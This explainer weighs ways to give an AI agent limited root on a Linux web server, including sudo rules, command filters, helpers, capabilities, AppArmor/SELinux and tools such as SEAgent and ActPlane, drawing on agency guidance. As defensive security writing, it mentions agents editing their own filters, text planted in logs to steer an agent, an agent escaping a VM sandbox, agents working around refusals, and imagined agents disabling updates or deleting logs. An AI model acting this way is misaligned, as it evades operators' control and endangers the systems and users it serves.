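| Linux capabilities | Use certain parts of root's power, none of which fits the three jobs | A capability allows too much; kernel flaws | Working out which capabilities are root-equivalent |
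| Mandatory access control | What another design permits, within a second limit | A loose policy; flaws in the code that enforces it | Writing the policy and testing it after updates |
| Full root in a disposable virtual machine | Anything inside the machine | Flaws or gaps at the machine's edge | Extra machines and a system for replacing the live server |

### Exact sudo rules that expire

With sudo, the administrator would write one rule for the restart and another for a fixed update command, each with a full path and exact arguments. Such rules tend to fail safely, since sudo refuses any command that differs from them, including one that names another service or adds an option. But an agent trying to get more detailed output may well add an option, get a refusal and start trying variations. Its instructions should therefore contain the permitted commands word for word.

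A rule can also have a time limit. According to sudo's manual, `NOTBEFORE` and `NOTAFTER` set when a rule starts and stops applying. The time stamp `20170214083000Z`, for example, means 8:30 UTC on 14 February 2017. Without the `Z` or a time zone, sudo uses local time. If an agent needs root for one evening's maintenance, its rule can expire at midnight, so an outsider who steers the agent a week later can't use that permission.

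The date controls only when a command may start. To stop a command that runs too long, an administrator can add a `TIMEOUT`, which sudo has supported since version 1.8.20. A number without a unit means seconds, so someone who writes `10` to mean ten minutes will stop the command after ten seconds. Timeouts suit restarts better than updates, because interrupting a package installation can leave the server in a worse state.

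The option applies to every command listed after it in the rule, unless another option overrides it. If an expiry date appears in the middle of the list, permission to run the earlier commands never expires.

A rule with a time limit grants the same permissions as a permanent one until it expires. An agent needs only a moment to misuse a root-equivalent command, and its changes remain after the rule expires. Someone also has to renew the rules, and a person who does this by hand will be tempted to set a distant expiry date. Software could issue a new rule for each task, but it would need root to edit the policy, and a bug in the software could give the agent any permission.

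Exact rules work well for restarting the web server but much less well for installing updates, because the rule specifies the command but not the contents of the packages it installs.

### Filters inside the agent's own software

Many coding agents have a command filter, which checks each command the model proposes against a list and then runs it, blocks it or asks the user. Setting one up takes minutes and doesn't require root. A filter can also stop harmful commands that don't involve sudo, such as one that deletes the website's files when the agent's account owns them.

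CVE records and vendor advisories from 2025 and 2026 show that the filters in several coding agents approved more commands than their developers intended. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks on the coding agents Amp, Claude Code and Cursor among its 11 case studies of real agent systems.

Even a filter without mistakes checks only the agent's request, not what a program does once it is running (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *ActPlane*, their paper, gives the example of a rule about saving changes to a project's history, which the filter can't enforce if a script that the agent wrote earlier saves the changes. Sudo has the same limitation, but it runs outside the agent's software, and only root can edit its policy file. If the agent's account owns the filter's settings, the agent may be able to change them.

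The worst arrangement for the web server would be an account with unrestricted sudo and a filter as its only limit. The operating system would allow every command, so the server's safety would depend on how well the filter recognises dangerous text. A filter is more useful in front of an account that already has little power. It can catch some mistakes early and explain a refusal better than sudo does, and the operating system still restricts any command that gets past it.

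### Helpers that accept a few requests

A privileged helper for this server might accept only two requests, "restart the web service" and "install pending security updates". The agent sends one of these requests to the helper, which already runs as root. The helper checks which account sent it, then performs the operation with its own fixed code, so the agent never supplies a command.

If an operation needs a value, the helper can accept only values of a certain type. For instance, if the administrator had kept the logs closed to the agent's account, a third request could return the latest lines of the web log, with a whole number between 1 and 500 as its only argument. A visitor's planted text might persuade the agent to ask for 500 lines, but the agent could not use this request to read a different file. A sudoers rule can come close to this with a regular expression, but a program that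 checks a number is easier to read and test.

The helper can also enforce conditions that sudo's rules cannot express. It could check the web server's configuration before a restart, or refuse a fourth restart within an hour and alert a person. The system's service manager starts the helper, so the helper doesn't inherit the agent's environment variables or working directory.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that fixed checks are most effective at an interface where a request has a clear meaning, which is a reason to expect this design to work well. Rules about very small actions, such as single mouse clicks, break easily, while very general rules are hard to enforce. "Restart the web service" falls between the two, and the administrator can decide whether to let the agent do it without studying every option of the program that carries it out.

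The helper can still become a confused deputy, and an error in its code may let a caller gain root. Someone also has to maintain it for as long as the server runs. A hundred-line helper is far easier to examine than sudo, but it will have had almost no outside scrutiny, while sudo has had decades of it. Before writing a helper, an administrator should check whether the system already has a suitable one. On most Linux systems, systemd and polkit can together let one account manage one named service.

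The list of requests a helper accepts tends to grow, since every unexpected problem is a reason to add another. A request called "run a maintenance script" would defeat the purpose of the helper if the agent could choose or edit the script.

The administrator could also divide the work between two agents, so that the one reading visitors' text cannot restart anything. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes what a group of agents can do in total from how many of them must act together to do it. An agent that starts a copy of itself with the same permissions adds no protection. A second model that reviews requests leaves the group's total power unchanged, but both models must go wrong for a harmful request to get through. For the web server, the log-reading agent should send the other agent a predefined report, such as "site not responding", because a free-text message could carry a visitor's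 instructions.

### Linux capabilities

According to CS50's *capabilities*, a copy of the Linux manual page, since version 2.2 the kernel has split the super-user's privileges into units called capabilities, which an administrator can turn on or off separately. A process can hold one without running as root, so capabilities seem to provide the limited root that sudo only approximates.

However, kernel capabilities don't correspond to individual administrative tasks. The service manager restarts web services, and the kernel has no capability for that. The capability for reading files regardless of their permissions covers every file on the machine, including the one that holds users' hashed passwords. A package installer would need several capabilities, including one that lets it write almost anywhere.

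Some capabilities are also equivalent to full root, though this is hard to tell from their names. Debian's copy of the manual lists `CAP_SETUID`, which lets a process change its user IDs to any value, including root's. According to *capabilities(7)*, `CAP_SETFCAP` lets a process attach any capability to a file, which is about as powerful.

Capabilities also differ in how much power they grant. The manual describes `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` as "overloaded" because developers assigned so many different privileges to it. In Linux 5.8, they created two separate capabilities for performance monitoring and for loading small programs into the kernel, but `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` still covers many other privileges. An administrator who gives an agent this capability gives it a large share of root's power.

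Removing capabilities from a process that still runs as user ID 0 is not enough either, because root owns most of the system's important files and the process can still change them as their owner.

Capabilities are more useful for the web server than for the agent. Traditionally, a web server had to start as root because ordinary accounts could not use the low-numbered network ports that browsers connect to. Linux has a capability that allows a program to use those ports, so the server can run under its own account from the start. This adds almost no overhead and removes one of the more likely ways for a harmless restart rule to become root-equivalent.

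### Mandatory access control

Mandatory access control adds a policy on top of ordinary file permissions. File owners cannot change this policy, and it can restrict even processes running as root. AppArmor and SELinux are the best-known implementations on Linux.

Sudo can place a permitted command under such a policy. In an example from Sudo's manual, the user alice may run any command as root, but only under an AppArmor profile:

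`alice ALL = (root) APPARMOR_PROFILE=my-profile ALL`

How much this rule restricts alice depends almost entirely on the profile, which the rule only names. A profile that lets a process read one directory and write nothing makes her root access nearly harmless, while one that permits everything gives her full root. A sudoers rule can similarly name an SELinux role, but a role the user gives on the command line overrides it. The rule therefore sets only a default, and SELinux's own policy has to limit what the user can do.

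For the web server, an AppArmor profile could keep the restart command away from unrelated files, which would limit the damage if the command does more than expected. Updates are much harder to confine. An installer has to replace system programs, so any profile loose enough for it to work would protect very little. Someone also has to adjust the profiles when software changes. And the profiles are only as reliable as AppArmor, which the CrackArmor flaws put in doubt in March 2026.

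*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a form of mandatory access control designed for agents. The system, SEAgent, checks the agent's tool calls instead of its requests to the kernel. Each tool has labels that describe, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive the action is and whether its output comes from a trusted source. SEAgent also keeps a graph of where information has travelled during the current request. One policy blocks sensitive actions once unverified outside text has reached the agent.

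On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both in tasks that used three or more tools (about 5% of those tasks). Checking the policies took a few milliseconds. With SEAgent's memory component on, the agent made fewer correct tool calls than an unprotected one (68% versus 73%).

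These are good results, but they don't transfer easily to the web server. If the administrator labels the log reader as a local tool, none of the published policies for injected text applies, and SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, whereas sudo would refuse it. If the administrator labels the log as unverified outside text, which is accurate, SEAgent blocks every restart that follows a reading of the log, even though reading the log and then restarting is the agent's normal work. The policy could require a person's approval instead, but SEAgent then offers to "always allow this pattern". A tired administrator will probably accept, which would remove the protection against text planted in the log.

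Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent oversteps only when an outsider prompts it. The second assumption excludes the persistence that seems to have caused many of OpenAI's incidents. SEAgent's policies could still stop some of that behaviour, but the 0% figure doesn't measure how often they would. The labels are also fixed, so SEAgent wouldn't detect if a trusted tool began to return text from somewhere else.

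ActPlane moves the check into the kernel, where it also covers programs that the agent's tools start. Zheng and colleagues first examined the instruction files for agents in 64 popular software projects. Of the 1,127 rules that software could check, only 26% included all the information needed for a check. The rest depended on the project or the task. For example, a kernel can't enforce "Run the tests before saving" until someone specifies which tests.

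ActPlane therefore lets the agent turn such instructions into precise rules for itself. An administrator can load stricter rules before the agent starts, and the agent cannot weaken them. On the web server, a rule could block a restart until the configuration check has succeeded, and return that reason to the agent. The explanation may matter a good deal, because GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around refusals much less often when they came with one.

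In a test of 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a demanding build of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4%. These slowdowns are small, but about a quarter of the unsafe behaviour still occurred, so ActPlane cannot be the only barrier. Zheng and colleagues also exclude attacks on the kernel and misuse of the capability for loading programs into it. A root process normally holds that capability, so ActPlane is better suited to restraining an agent with an ordinary account than one with unrestricted root.

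Some useful rules limit where information can go. *ContractWarden* (2026) notes that AppArmor and similar tools don't automatically express a rule such as "once the agent has read this file, keep its contents off the network, even if they pass through another file". This rule would suit an agent that reads a web log containing visitors' addresses. ContractWarden aims to enforce such limits in the kernel, under terms that a person has approved.

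All of these tools rely on the Linux kernel, in which OpenAI's agents found 948 ways to gain privileges. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) notes that a limit is only as strong as the code enforcing it. Its design puts each agent and each tool in a separate compartment on seL4, a kernel small enough to verify mathematically. An agent can reach a tool only through a specific permission, called a capability, which is much narrower than a Linux capability. An administrator can fix these permissions before the system starts and check what a whole team of agents could do together. Moving an existing Linux web server to seL4 would mean rebuilding much of the system, so this approach is more realistic for a new product than for the agent in this example.

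### Full root in a disposable virtual machine

The administrator could also give the agent full root inside a virtual machine that is easy to delete. The agent can then install any package and edit any configuration file without a sudo rule. Shell escapes, wildcards and leaked variables don't matter there, because they could only give the agent power it already has.

If an agent has full root on a machine, the security boundary is the machine itself rather than a sudo rule, so the administrator has to protect whatever the agent can reach from inside it. A web server usually holds a private key that proves the site's identity, and often a database password. Root can read both. Deleting the machine afterwards does not make a copied key secret again, and a password that works on the main database gives the agent power far beyond the machine.

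The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advises organisations to count keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius", the area that a failure can damage, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). The NCSC also recommends blocking network connections by default and allowing only necessary ones. A web server, for example, has to answer visitors but seldom needs to open its own connections, except to a database and an update repository.

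An agent in a virtual machine can still reach any folders the host shares with it and any management interface the machine can contact. Flaws in the software that separates the machine from the host can also let the agent escape. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers had got Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to break out of a virtual machine and reach the host. A virtual machine is still a much stronger barrier than a sudoers rule, but it shouldn't run on a computer that holds anything the agent must never see.

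A live web server isn't really disposable, since visitors are using it. The agent can work on a copy instead, and a separate system can put the finished copy into service, but anything the agent left in the copy goes live with it. It is safer for the agent to write instructions for building the server. People and software can review the instructions, and a deployment system that the agent doesn't control can build the new server from them, so the agent never has root on the production machine.

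This takes extra computing power, a reliable build system and time for review. Organisations that already build servers this way will have little to add, but a small company with one hand-configured server would have to change how it manages that server. Someone or something must still restart the live site if it stops responding at night, so even this design may need one exact sudo rule or a small helper.

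### Why updates remain the hard case

Unlike a restart, which does the same thing every time, an update brings in new code. The administrator cannot review that code in advance, because nobody knows today which packages will need repairs next month.

Some update problems also require judgement. A new version may conflict with a configuration file that someone has edited, or need a restart at a busy time. An agent could be most helpful with these problems, but it might need to edit system files, remove packages or change where the installer looks for them. Each of these powers can be equivalent to root. Refusing to install updates is also unsafe, because attackers now need little time to turn a published fix into an exploit.

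A reasonable compromise is an update job that the agent can start but not change. The administrator writes the job, and root owns it and its settings. The job installs security updates from the operating system's own repository and checks their signatures. The agent sends a request with no arguments, through a helper or a sudo rule that permits only that exact command, and then reads the result. It cannot name a package, add a repository or choose an option.

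An outsider who steers the agent can then do little more than start an update at an inconvenient time. Limiting the job to one run a day reduces even that risk. As with any permitted command, the job must not read files that the agent can edit.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from agencies in five countries, describes two imagined cases that show the difference. In one, an organisation gives an update agent permission to write anywhere on its computers. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. An agent that could only trigger a fixed job would have installed the patch but could not have deleted the logs.

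In the other case, an agent whose goal is to maximize a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. An update job that only the agent could start would not prevent this, since the agent might never start it. The job should therefore also run on a schedule that the agent cannot change, though the agent could still request an earlier run.

The drawback is that the agent can't repair a failed update. It can read the error, work out the likely cause and write to a person, who may not see the message until morning. This matters little on a server where a few hours' delay is acceptable. On other servers, the agent could try the repair on a disposable copy, so that the person only has to decide whether to apply it.

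Many Linux distributions can install security updates automatically, without an agent. That leaves the agent to check that the website still works, notice failed updates and explain the problem, and most of this needs no root access. For repetitive tasks, the same guidance advises organisations to consider other solutions that may carry less risk than an agent, which seems right for routine updates.

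### What national cyber agencies advise

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. Two US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, wrote it with the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend never giving AI agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

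Taken literally, this rules out most root access on a production server. Restarting a test website would qualify as low-risk, but installing updates on a hospital's web server would not. Organisations that go ahead anyway can still use the more detailed recommendations, several of which apply directly to limited root:

- **Temporary privileges.** An agent should receive credentials for a privileged action when it needs them and lose them when the job is done. Sudo's expiry dates are a crude version of this.
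- **No self-promotion.** Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. If they pass privileges on to other agents, there should be an expiry time and a record of who granted what.
- **Protected logs.** Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them.
- **Human approval.** A person should approve actions where a mistake would be costly, such as resetting a system. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, not the agent.
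- **Fresh checks.** Software should check permissions at each request, because a decision made when the agent started may be out of date. Sudo already consults its policy each time.

The guidance is less convincing on lists of commands. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may exceed their intended privileges if an allowlist is incomplete or outdated. An outdated allowlist can have this effect, but an incomplete one normally blocks commands the agent should be allowed to run. The Directorate also recommends denylists as "hard constraints". Sudo's history suggests that a denylist is a useful extra precaution but unreliable as the main limit.

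Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC similarly recommended giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time and revoking elevated access once a task is complete. If an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions, the NCSC considers the agent not ready for use.

On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation, the NCSC published further interim advice. According to Mascellino, the NCSC warned organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or an agent's software, and said agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. It recommended a separate identity for each agent and robust sandboxes for riskier uses.

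It also advised organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the network and to the model. An administrator who relies on sudo should prepare a separate way to do this, because deleting a sudoers rule only blocks later requests. A command already running as root continues, and the agent's account cannot stop it.
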